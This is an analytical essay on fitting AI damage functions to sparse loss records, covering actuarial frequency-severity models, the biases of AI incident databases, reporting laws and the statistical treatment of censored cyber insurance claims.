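# Calibrating AI damage functions against sparse incident and cyber loss records

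## What a damage function is and what loss records must supply

A damage function is a curve that gives the expected loss at each strength of a hazard. Insurers use such curves for storms, floods and earthquakes, with measures such as wind speed or water depth on the horizontal axis. A damage function for AI would instead use a measure of capability, such as a benchmark score or an index of several scores. At each level of capability, it would give the expected loss per unit of exposure, where exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or policies insured. Fitting the curve requires records of past losses, but there are few for AI, and most were made for other purposes.

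### From wind speed to an insured loss

Insurers turned to damage functions after relying on past losses had failed them. Hurricane Andrew caused $20 billion of insured losses in 1992 and bankrupted several insurers. According to *Catastrophe Models (Property)* (2024), a guide from the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, the hurricane led the industry to adopt catastrophe models. These programs, first built in the 1980s, simulate thousands of plausible disasters and estimate the cost of each. Modellers have since extended them to terrorism, liability and cyber-attacks.

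Rohatgi (2026), in *Catastrophe Modeling Insights*, describes how the four parts of a modern catastrophe model fit together. The hazard module generates storms, each with its own frequency, and calculates the wind speed at every insured building. The exposure module lists the buildings, with their location, construction and insured value. The vulnerability module holds the damage functions, which are often S-shaped because light winds cause almost no damage and a building cannot lose more than its whole value. The financial module then applies policy terms such as the deductible, which the policyholder bears, and the limit, above which the insurer stops paying.

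Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild, and a simulated storm brings a gust at which the curve gives a mean damage ratio of 10%. On average, a tenth of the value is lost at that ratio, so the expected damage is $40,000. If the damage were exactly $40,000, the insurer would pay $35,000 after a $5,000 deductible.

The same gust can damage one house and leave the house next door untouched. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of an open-source modelling platform, attributes such differences to factors that nobody can know or model, and represents them with a probability distribution around the mean at each point of the curve. A damage function averages over these differences, so one loss far above the average proves little about the curve.

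Keeping hazard, exposure and the damage function separate lets modellers tell which has changed. In *NatPar*, a paper on weather insurance, Assa (2026) notes that assessing climate risk for a whole portfolio requires separating changes in hazard from changes in exposure, because the two interact. Coastal losses may grow because storms have strengthened or because people have built more houses, and the damage function for a brick house could be the same in both cases.

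### Putting capability on the horizontal axis

A catastrophe model treats a gust of wind as an event, and estimates the chance of the event in one module and the damage it does in another. AI capability is instead a standing condition. A model that scores 70% on a hacking benchmark has that score all year, whether or not anyone uses it to break into a hospital. The AI curve therefore has to account for how often harm happens at a given level of capability as well as how bad the harm is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, a proxy for the hazard that does not yet measure harm.

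Researchers have gone furthest in joining the two for cyber-attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) computes the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as N × P × h: the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. AI could raise any of these. In the paper's central calculation, AI adds attempts and, on some attack routes, raises the success rate, while harm per success stays fixed. The evidence on capability comes from a simulated corporate network that an AI agent has to get through in 32 steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar product and starts with the harm expected without AI, so AI's contribution is the difference between the harm with AI and the harm without it.

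Neither work fits its curve to losses. Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative, and Murray and colleagues use expert estimates because there is so little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI. A flood engineer can measure the water line in a house, look up the repair bill and plot one against the other. For an AI loss, the measure of the AI's capability is usually missing. For example, the victim of a phishing email seldom knows whether a model wrote it, or which one.

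The curve also doesn't have to rise as models become more capable. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of these conversations grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33% while models became more capable. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to better safeguards. Their estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which they extended to every other chatbot.

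### Frequency, severity and exposure

A damage function for AI gives the expected loss per unit of exposure, which actuaries call the pure premium, as a function of capability. Insurers split this loss into two factors. Frequency is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and severity is the size of the loss when an event happens. In an example from Werner and Modlin's actuarial textbook, 2,000,000 insured units produce 100,000 claims costing $300 million in total. The frequency is 5% and the severity is $3,000, so their product, the pure premium, is $150.

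The two factors can move in opposite directions. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) put data breaches into the form of a catastrophe model and argue that firms may get better at containing the cost of a breach while breaches remain large and frequent. Total losses could then stay flat even as attacks get worse.

A simple model of how losses arrive justifies multiplying frequency by severity. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, model the total loss over a period as a compound Poisson process: a random number N of events occurs, event i costs Z<sub>i</sub>, and the total is Z<sub>1</sub> + … + Z<sub>N</sub>. If the sizes are independent of the number of events, the expected total equals the expected number times the mean size. This holds only for expectations. One very large claim can double a year's total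 even when the underlying frequency and mean severity are unchanged, and this happens more often when the tail index (the exponent that measures how fast the chance of a loss falls as its size grows) is lower.

Exposure is often hard to measure. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, gives the actuary's basic equation, exposure units × frequency × severity = expected losses, and notes that the units are only a proxy for the true exposure. Car insurers count car-months, but a car with a drunk driver on a crowded street is far more exposed to a collision than the same car in a locked garage. A count of chatbot conversations has the same weakness. If people stop asking a chatbot for recipes and start letting it run their bank accounts, the count may stay level while the opportunity for harm grows, and that growth will wrongly appear as a rise in frequency.

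There may be no usable count for deliberate harm. Attackers don't disclose their activity and failed attacks go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues had to leave cyber-attacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable".

### The recorded-loss equation

Expected losses are still some way from recorded losses. Somebody has to decide that AI played a part, and somebody has to report the loss. With both steps added, the actuary's equation becomes:

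**recorded loss = exposure × frequency(capability) × severity(capability) × share attributed to AI × share reported**

In symbols, R = E × f(c) × s(c) × a × r, where c is the capability measure. The records contain only R, not the damage function D(c) = f(c) × s(c), which is the product of the two terms that depend on c.

Attribution, the term a, is the decision that AI was involved in a loss or caused some share of it. An incident database includes only events labeled as involving AI, so its a depends on how freely journalists and editors apply that label. A file of all cyber claims has an a of 1, and AI's part in those losses has to be worked out afterwards. D(c) covers every loss of the kind under study, with or without AI. AI's contribution is the difference between D(c) and the losses that would have occurred without AI, a baseline that Murray and colleagues estimate first.

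The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event enters a given record. It equals r, the share of total dollar losses that the record captures, only when large and small losses have the same chance of being recorded. If nine firms lose $10,000 each, a tenth firm loses $1 million, and only the tenth makes the news, a record built from news reports contains 10% of the events but 92% of the money lost.

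Nobody knows precisely how large r is for losses involving AI. For cybercrime in general, Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, across 859,532 complaints, and an estimate of global cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Dividing the reported losses by the global estimate gives about 3%, with a range from under 2% to 17% across the interval. This ratio is not a true reporting share, because the global estimate covers the whole world and includes spending on defence, for which no victim files a complaint.

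### A doubling and its explanations

Suppose that a record of AI-related fraud shows $50 million of losses in one year and $100 million in the next, and that the leading models score much higher in the second year. A flat damage function can account for the whole rise if exposure grew by 40% and the share of losses reported grew by 43%, since 1.40 × 1.43 ≈ 2.00, so the two points alone don't establish a slope. The table compares this explanation with some others. Each entry is the second year's value divided by the first year's.

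| Explanation | Exposure | Damage function | Share attributed to AI | Share reported | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More use, more reporting | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| More harm per use | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Looser labelling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| More use, reporting and labelling, less harm per use | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 2.00 |

More entries of the same sort would not help distinguish the explanations. A million fraud cases would determine the recorded loss very precisely but leave the other columns as undetermined as before, because the records contain only their product. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

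Information from outside the record can distinguish these explanations. For exposure, the analyst needs a count of users, transactions or policies in both years. For reporting, the analyst could survey a random sample of people about whether they lost money and whether they told anyone. If the share of lost money that victims reported went from 10% to 14.3%, that would account for the 43% rise. For attribution, one team can relabel a sample of cases from both years under a single rule. If part of the rise is still unexplained, the analyst has to show that it follows AI capability and not just the passage of time. It would help to compare groups that faced more and less capable systems in the same year, and to examine losses in which AI could not have played a part.

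Outside information also has errors, and these multiply. If exposure grew by between 20% and 60%, the share reported grew by between 20% and 70%, and labelling did not change, then dividing 2 by the product of the two growth factors puts the damage function's ratio between 0.74 and 1.39. Harm per unit of exposure may therefore have fallen by a quarter or risen by nearly two-fifths. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem with chatbots. Allowing for errors of roughly a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, they found a 58.6% probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell, and assigned another 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

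A badly incomplete loss record can still give a usable trend, because an unknown reporting share cancels out of the comparison between two years if it is the same in both. A steep damage curve is also much easier to detect than a shallow one, since a change in reporting habits could easily hide a 40% rise in damage but could hardly hide a tenfold rise. Murray and colleagues remark that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise and yearly harm figures show no effect, reviewers have something definite to examine.

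### The records and the order of work

Most of the available evidence sits in four kinds of record:

- Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, gather news reports of harm involving AI so that others can learn from the failures; they lean towards dramatic events reported in English.
- Insurers keep claims files because they have to pay the claims, set money aside for those still open and price the next year's policies.
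- Breach cost surveys, of which the best known comes from IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, draw on interviews with companies and give other companies a benchmark for what a breach costs.
- Complaint files, such as those of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, hold what victims of online crime have told the authorities, in the first place for the use of investigators.

Legal reporting duties have so far added little to these records. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's rules send reports of serious incidents to authorities that have no mandate to publish them, and California's rules apply to only a few developers and the most serious events. Of the four kinds of record, only insurers' files have a proper denominator, because an insurer knows how many policies could have produced a claim. Wheatley and colleagues still distrust historical claims as a measure of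 loss, because coverage varies between policies and is typically incomplete.

An analyst fits a curve to such material by working through the terms of the equation. The first step is to count events, remove duplicates and divide by a measure of exposure to get a frequency. The analyst then estimates the size of the losses, correcting for deductibles, policy limits and open claims, and decides which losses, or what share of them, to attribute to AI. The tail needs separate treatment because a few severe events may account for most of the total loss. It makes sense to test the losses against a capability measure only after these steps. Finally, expert judgement fills in what the records leave open.

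An insurer with a short record of hurricanes can extend it by using meteorology to simulate storms that have never happened but physically could. AI insurers have no comparable physics to draw on. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing AI services, finds too little history of AI catastrophes to show how strongly losses cluster across customers, and concludes that the only option is to use analogues such as cloud outages. Carpenter and colleagues warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of disasters that have not happened, and that insurance underwriters, working independently of that group, estimate the probability and loss for each.

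## Counting harm from AI incident databases

Most public counts of AI harm start from the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both rely on news reports, but their errors differ because volunteers and editors build the first, while language models sort reports for the second. To turn either count into a frequency, an analyst must estimate how many events are missing and how much people were using AI.

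### How an event becomes an entry

An event has to pass six stages to enter either database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it, and pass that record to someone who publishes it. The published report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these stages multiply. If an event had a 60% chance of passing each stage, its chance of being recorded in the database would be just under 5%. A fatal robotaxi crash will probably be included, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press probably won't be.

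Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database, mostly by submitting articles they happen to read. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. If a few of these people lose interest or start using keyword alerts, the count can change even if the amount of harm stays the same.

Human editors then decide what to do with each article. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event in which an AI system played a causal role and which led to harm or a credible near miss. They judge causation by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system. The bar for harm is fairly low. A court filing with AI errors can qualify even if the lawyers later correct it, and so can a narrowly avoided collision. Some entries therefore involve no financial loss.

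Editors add a later lawsuit, recall or regulator's report about the same event to the existing entry, which limits duplicates. Deciding what counts as one event is harder. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could count this as one incident or as one per family. The current guide also lets editors create one entry for a whole campaign and another for a single attack within it, so a simple count can include the same attack twice. Dates are also uncertain, because editors who can't find the date of the event may have to use the date of a lawsuit or even of the article, which can move an old event into a recent year.

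The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and language models label each cluster as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated. Articles are grouped within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article a week later may create a second event. The monitor also includes general articles about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases of self-harm involving chatbots and found 85 matching entries from 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, four cases remained.

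These methods help explain why the totals are so far apart. In mid-2026 the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. It had just over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,200 for October 2025. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* now gives 1,600. But editors also add old events, so the number of entries they create in a year isn't the number of incidents that happened that year.

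### Severity scores and losses

An entry in the AI Incident Database has fields for the date, the developer and the harmed parties, but none for the amount lost. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* partly fills this gap with severity scores. A language model reads the reports behind each entry and rates several types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

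These scores are ordinal, so they rank harms without giving the distance between them. A 4 is worse than a 2, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. A single level can also include both harms and near misses. On an older scale at the AI Incident Database, "moderate" covers an injury, a near-injury, and a material effect on someone's finances, so one moderate incident might have cost millions of dollars and another nothing.

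Adding up severity scores requires choosing weights, which can determine the result. Abraham and colleagues rated 75 self-driving incidents and gave the 33 negligible ones a weight of 1 each, the 39 minor ones 3 and the three substantial ones 10. The substantial incidents therefore made up 17% of the weighted total. Weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 would keep the same order but raise that share to 88%. Although people had died in some of the crashes, no incident was rated "severe", probably because the ratings came from a field on national security impact.

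The ratings are also unreliable. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently scored ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.31. Several language models matched or beat this figure when compared with the labels the reviewers later agreed on, but 0.31 is weak agreement. The scores can help an analyst find incidents that may have been costly, but the analyst still has to look up what each one cost.

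### A test against California's collision reports

California offers a rare chance to compare news-based counts with compulsory ones. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the number of these collision reports each month with the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. They give this period as 85 months, but it is 74.

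The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Because journalists may take a while to pick up a story, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and no shift produced a statistically significant correlation.

They then sorted the months into six phases, separately for each series. The phases range from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to a steady high level. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.062. They could not match in 46 of the months, because the database had no incidents in those months while California had at least one collision in every month. They matched in 13 of the other 39.

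The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the next six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute this rise to a surge in media coverage. It could easily be chance, but an analyst with only the database would have had no sign that collisions had fallen.

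The correlation of 0.123 is low partly because the database contains so few self-driving incidents. California's 793 reports average about 11 a month, while the database averages fewer than one. Even if reporters were unbiased and had the same 6% chance of covering each collision, the expected correlation would be only about 0.36, assuming the monthly number of collisions had a standard deviation of 5. The observed correlation is lower, but the upper end of its 95% interval, which runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.34, is only slightly below that.

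The two series also cover different events. The 75 incidents in the study include some outside California, others involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, and one involving a navigation app during a wildfire. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from the choice of incidents rather than from the media.

Monthly counts from the AI Incident Database are evidently too sparse and uneven to show when collisions in California rise or fall. Yearly totals would be less noisy, and the database might track deaths better, since journalists seldom ignore them. It might track harm from chatbots much less well, because their conversations are private. A comparison in one field cannot show how well the database tracks other kinds of harm, and most other fields have no compulsory record to compare it with.

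### Framing a question that a count can answer

Before turning to a database, Mengesha and colleagues define a question by specifying who or what is at risk, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event, and the period. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [events] per [period]?" It determines which entries to count and which exposure to divide by. For example, a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help excludes adults and attempted suicides. When such near-matches far outnumber the full matches, the question may be too narrow.

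The analyst next grades the evidence. A direct count from an authority is best, followed by an estimate pieced together from partial sources, and then a range from experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should abstain.

Self-driving crashes are counted directly. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes that happen while automated driving is on, or within 30 seconds of its use, if they meet criteria such as an airbag going off or someone going to hospital. Companies filed 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Most involved property damage, and some crashes may appear twice because two companies can report the same one.

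The mileage is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues used an industry association's figures to estimate that self-driving cars covered 57 million miles in 2024. For 2025, they took the roughly 170 million miles that Waymo, the largest operator, had driven in total by December and divided by its estimated share of the industry. This gave about 300 million miles for all companies, 187 million of them in 2025. By these estimates, the rate fell from about 9.4 reports per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, even though the number of reports almost doubled.

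Waymo's share is the least reliable number in this calculation. The company accounted for 49% of the industry's miles as of May 2025 but 68% of the crash reports, and Mengesha and colleagues averaged the two. A share of 49% would give a 2025 rate of 4.4 reports per million miles, and 68% would give 7.5. The rate falls in both cases, so the direction of the trend is fairly certain, though its size is less so.

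**Chatbots and self-harm.** No authority counts chatbot conversations about self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated their number from other sources. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all chatbots and to every month of both years, as weekly US users grew from about 34 million to 243 million. This gave them totals of 4 million and 12 million conversations.

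The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. It was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The estimated fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from these test results. Because the tests used deliberately challenging conversations, the true share was probably lower in both years. The fall could still be real if ordinary conversations improved in step with the difficult ones.

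The AI Incident Database would have given a very different trend. A language model found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. It estimated that those 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events. Almost all of these events came from two entries, one about OpenAI's figures on suicidal users and one about chatbot characters that seemed to promote various harms. Of the other entries, six were about individuals and three were about safety tests.

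| Measure of harm | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Harmful events described in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | at least 5,000-fold |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

An entry can stand for one person or for tens of thousands, and one press release can outweigh all the individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues designed their software to abstain if either period has fewer than three full matches, so the two entries from 2024 are too few to support a trend. They treat the database only as a lower limit on the harm, and a lower limit of two barely constrains an estimate of 2.4 million.

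### Correcting for delay, attention and exposure

Incident databases always undercount recent months because some reports have yet to arrive. The standard correction, known as nowcasting, divides the current count by the share of incidents that would normally have been reported by now. If a fifth are normally reported within the month and the database has three, the corrected count is 15. The correction also magnifies chance variation, from about 1.7 in the original count to nearly 9 in the corrected one.

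The correction matters more in some fields than in others. Abraham and colleagues found that the average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days. For deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI) since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% of incidents in the database had arrived within four months. Nowcasting can only account for late reports, not for incidents that nobody ever reports.

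Media attention is harder to remove. In their deepfake study, which covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, Abraham and colleagues used Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of attention. They fitted the model

log μ = α + β<sub>1</sub>t + β<sub>2</sub>t² + β<sub>3</sub>m + log E,

where μ is the expected number of incidents in a month, t is time, m is search interest and E is exposure. A rise of one standard deviation in searches went with 88% more incidents, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.12). People also search for deepfakes because a serious attack has just happened, so the correction may remove some real harm along with the publicity.

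Media attention can start with the database itself. In early 2026, a post on the database's blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

For self-driving cars in California, exposure is the number of miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million miles there in autonomous mode, and the AI Incident Database listed 39 self-driving incidents. The monthly incident count was flat while the rate per mile fell, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The rate is also slightly inconsistent because it includes some incidents from outside California but only miles driven in the state.

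Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing website, as a proxy for exposure. They measured popularity by the stars users gave each program, halving a star's weight every two years. On this basis, incidents rose above the expected level in March 2022 and stayed above it on average for the remaining 43 months.

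A star works much like a bookmark, so it doesn't show how often someone uses the program, and star counts miss everyone who uses a commercial service. These gaps matter most at the end of the period, from February to September 2025. The database then had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, but the adjusted level was close to its historical average because the number of stars had grown too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

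Another problem with using their adjusted figures as a frequency is that they show how far each month departs from the model's prediction, which already includes a curved time trend. If harm per use rose steadily for eight years, the trend would absorb most of the rise, leaving little of it in the adjusted figures. The figures can help date a sudden change, but a damage function has to include the rise itself.

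In some fields the data are too poor to correct. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often US police wrongly arrest someone after a facial-recognition error. They found only a handful of documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies, but no totals for state and local police, who run most searches. Because the two figures are four orders of magnitude apart, they gave no estimate, as they did for cyber-attacks on financial firms. A count of documented arrests would have looked more precise, but a few more lawsuits could have raised it.

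### Whether stable biases cancel out

Mengesha and colleagues assume that reporting biases are stable enough to cancel out of a trend. This is plausible for the federal crash reports, since companies are legally required to submit them to the same regulator. If the true crash rate had stayed constant, the share of crashes that companies report would have had to fall by 42% in a single year to produce the observed drop. A change in the reporting criteria might cause such a fall, but ordinary carelessness is unlikely to.

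The argument is much weaker for news-based counts. The estimated number of conversations with a bad response grew 1.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, while matching entries grew sixfold in the AI Incident Database and almost tenfold in the uncleaned OECD monitor. If the conversation estimate is right, such a conversation was about 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry in the AI Incident Database in 2025 as in 2024. This figure is rough because the database had only two matching entries in 2024. Most of the individual entries are also about deaths and lawsuits, which could have grown faster than bad responses in general. Still, the figure does not support the idea that reporting was stable.

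Reporting habits have changed in other ways. Before 2019, deepfake incidents often took years to reach the database; now they take a day. Atherton and McGregor also revised the rules for editors in October 2026, so future entries may differ from earlier ones even if the events are similar.

Reporting biases can also distort the trend in total incidents when each bias is stable. Suppose that 10% of deepfake scams and 1% of wrongful credit refusals reach a database. If there are 1,000 of each in the first year, the database gains 110 entries. If there are 1,500 scams and 500 refusals in the second year, it gains 155. The number of harmful events hasn't changed, but the number of entries has risen by 41% because the mix has shifted towards the kind that journalists cover. Such a shift may well be happening. According to MIT, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around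 half of reported incidents, after a dramatic increase since 2022. Trends within one narrow type of harm are therefore more reliable than trends in the total.

Epidemiologists can estimate the reporting probability by comparing two lists of cases. If one list has 100 cases, another has 50, and 25 appear on both, then the first list contains half of the cases on the second. It probably contains half of all cases too, so there were about 200. This works only if the lists are independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on much the same news, so a case on one is more likely to be on the other, and the method would underestimate how many are missing. Court records or insurance claims would make a better second list.

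### What reporting laws will add

Compulsory reports made the self-driving estimates possible, and new laws extend compulsory reporting to AI more generally. Mengesha and colleagues found that only three places had AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities, with no mandate to publish |
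| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, with no mandate to publish |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state, with no duty to publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Similar events to California | The state, with no duty to publish |

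Most harm would fall outside these laws even if the authorities published everything. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that California's thresholds are high: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's definition has no such high figures, but it also generally requires that harm has already happened. Companies have no measurable standard for "serious" harm to someone's health.

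Both laws also assess incidents one at a time. When people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes without consent, it produced about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. Each image might rank as only a minor or moderate harm, so assessing them individually could miss them all. Gomez and colleagues see the same problem with psychological harm from chatbots, which continues at a low level across millions of users and has no clear beginning or end.

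A threshold of $1 billion truncates the data for a damage function by leaving out every smaller loss, and many years might contain no entries at all. The EU's rules for digital failures at financial firms are closer to what an analyst needs, because their criteria include a financial impact of more than €100,000 and firms must combine related incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule for AI would capture many more losses, but outsiders could calculate a frequency from the reports only if regulators published them with a measure of use, as California does for self-driving cars.

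## Estimating loss size from insurers' cyber claims

Insurers' cyber claims include a dollar amount for each event, which incident databases lack, so an analyst can use them to estimate severity. But that amount depends on the policy's terms and on when the analyst looks, as well as on the damage. For example, a $3 million loss could appear as $350,000 in its first week and as $2.05 million when the file closes.

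### From an attack to a claims file

Suppose that ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, shuts down a manufacturer with $50 million in revenue. The company's cyber policy has a $50,000 deductible and pays at most $2 million above it. The company notifies its insurer within days, and a claims handler sets a $300,000 reserve, an estimate of what the insurer will eventually pay. Over the next two months, the costs of investigators, data recovery and lost production come in, and the handler raises the reserve to $700,000. Nine months after the attack, employees whose data the attackers stole bring a class action, which settles in the third year. The total loss is $1.2 million, of which the insurer pays $1.15 million.

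The ground-up loss, which includes the deductible, is therefore $1.2 million. An analyst would have found $350,000 in the file in the first week and $750,000 after two months. Actuaries call this change loss development, and lawsuits can prolong it for years. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), an analysis of claims from a US cyber insurer, found that 6% of ransomware claims and 4% of data breach claims from 2023 and 2024 had led to class actions.

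If the manufacturer had lost $30,000, the insurer would have paid nothing, and the file might show only that the loss was below $50,000. If it had lost $3 million, the insurer would have paid its $2 million limit, and the file would show a ground-up loss of $2.05 million. Both losses are censored, meaning that the record gives a bound instead of the amount. At-Bay's largest claim in 2025 for business interruption, or income lost while systems were down, reached the policy's $5 million limit, and the insurer thinks the actual cost was probably much higher.

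The manufacturer might also not report a $30,000 loss, knowing that it would get nothing back, so the insurer would have no file on it. This is called truncation, and it is harder to correct than censoring because nobody knows how many losses are missing.

Recovered money also makes it harder to decide what loss amount to record. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report*, from another cyber insurer, describes a distributor that wired $2.1 million to a fraudster posing as its landlord. Within a day, all but about $100 had been frozen in the banking system. The distributor paid its $100,000 deductible, and the policy covered $11,700 for investigators and lawyers. An analyst could enter this event as a $2.1 million theft, a $111,700 ground-up loss or an $11,700 payment.

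### The likelihood of a partly observed loss

An analyst can still use claims that give only a bound on the loss. The usual method is to choose a family of distributions, such as the lognormal (in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve), and find the parameters that make the full set of claims most probable. Let f(x) be the probability density of a ground-up loss of x, and F(x) the probability that a loss is no larger than x. Let d be the deductible and u the most the insurer will pay above it.

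| What the file shows | What the analyst knows | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A closed claim, paid in part or full below the limit | The loss was x | f(x) |
| No payment, because the loss was below the deductible | The loss was less than d | F(d) |
| A payment at the limit | The loss was at least d + u | 1 − F(d + u) |

The likelihood of the file is the product of these terms, each calculated using that claim's own deductible and limit. The manufacturer's three possible losses would contribute f($1.2 million), F($50,000) and 1 − F($2.05 million).

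If the file omits losses below the deductible d, the analyst has to condition on each recorded loss exceeding d. A loss known to be exactly x then contributes f(x) / [1 − F(d)] to the likelihood, and a loss at the limit u contributes [1 − F(d + u)] / [1 − F(d)]. For an open claim, the analyst can project the final cost from how older claims developed. More cautiously, the analyst can treat the amount paid so far, p, as a lower bound, which contributes 1 − F(d + p) if the file also includes losses below the deductible. The lower bound fails if the insurer later recovers some of the money.

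Failing to correct for deductibles can create a false trend in loss size. Suppose that ground-up losses are lognormal with a median of $40,000, and that their logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. If every policy has a $10,000 deductible, the median among losses that lead to a payment is about $74,000. If insurers raise the deductible to $25,000, that median rises by more than half, to about $117,000, even though the attacks and the damage haven't changed.

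### Verizon's 69,683 claims

The *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) by Verizon, the US telecoms company, uses claims from CyberAcuView, an organisation that major cyber insurers founded to pool their data. The study covers 69,683 claims by US policyholders for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Of these, 38,181 have a recorded loss.

Verizon estimates each ground-up loss by adding the deductible to what the insurer has paid or reserved. Half of the losses exceed $83,000, a tenth exceed $920,000, and one in forty exceeds $5 million. The chart of this distribution uses 24,873 claims, and the study does not explain why it leaves out the other 13,308 claims with a recorded loss.

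Verizon deliberately withholds the mean, partly to keep language models from picking it up and spreading it, but discloses that it has seven figures. The omission is a problem for fitting a damage function, which requires the mean severity. A mean of $1 million, the lowest seven-figure value, would be 12 times the median and larger than about nine in ten losses. The typical claim is therefore a poor guide to the expected loss, which depends heavily on the few largest claims.

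Losses grow with company size, but more slowly than revenue. The median loss is about $38,000 for companies with revenue under $25 million, $96,000 for those between $25 million and $250 million, and $283,000 for larger ones. The largest 2.5% of losses start at around $1 million for the smallest group and $22 million for the largest. The order reverses when losses are measured as a share of annual revenue. The top 2.5% exceed 7% of revenue for the smallest companies, compared with a threshold of no more than 2% for the other two groups.

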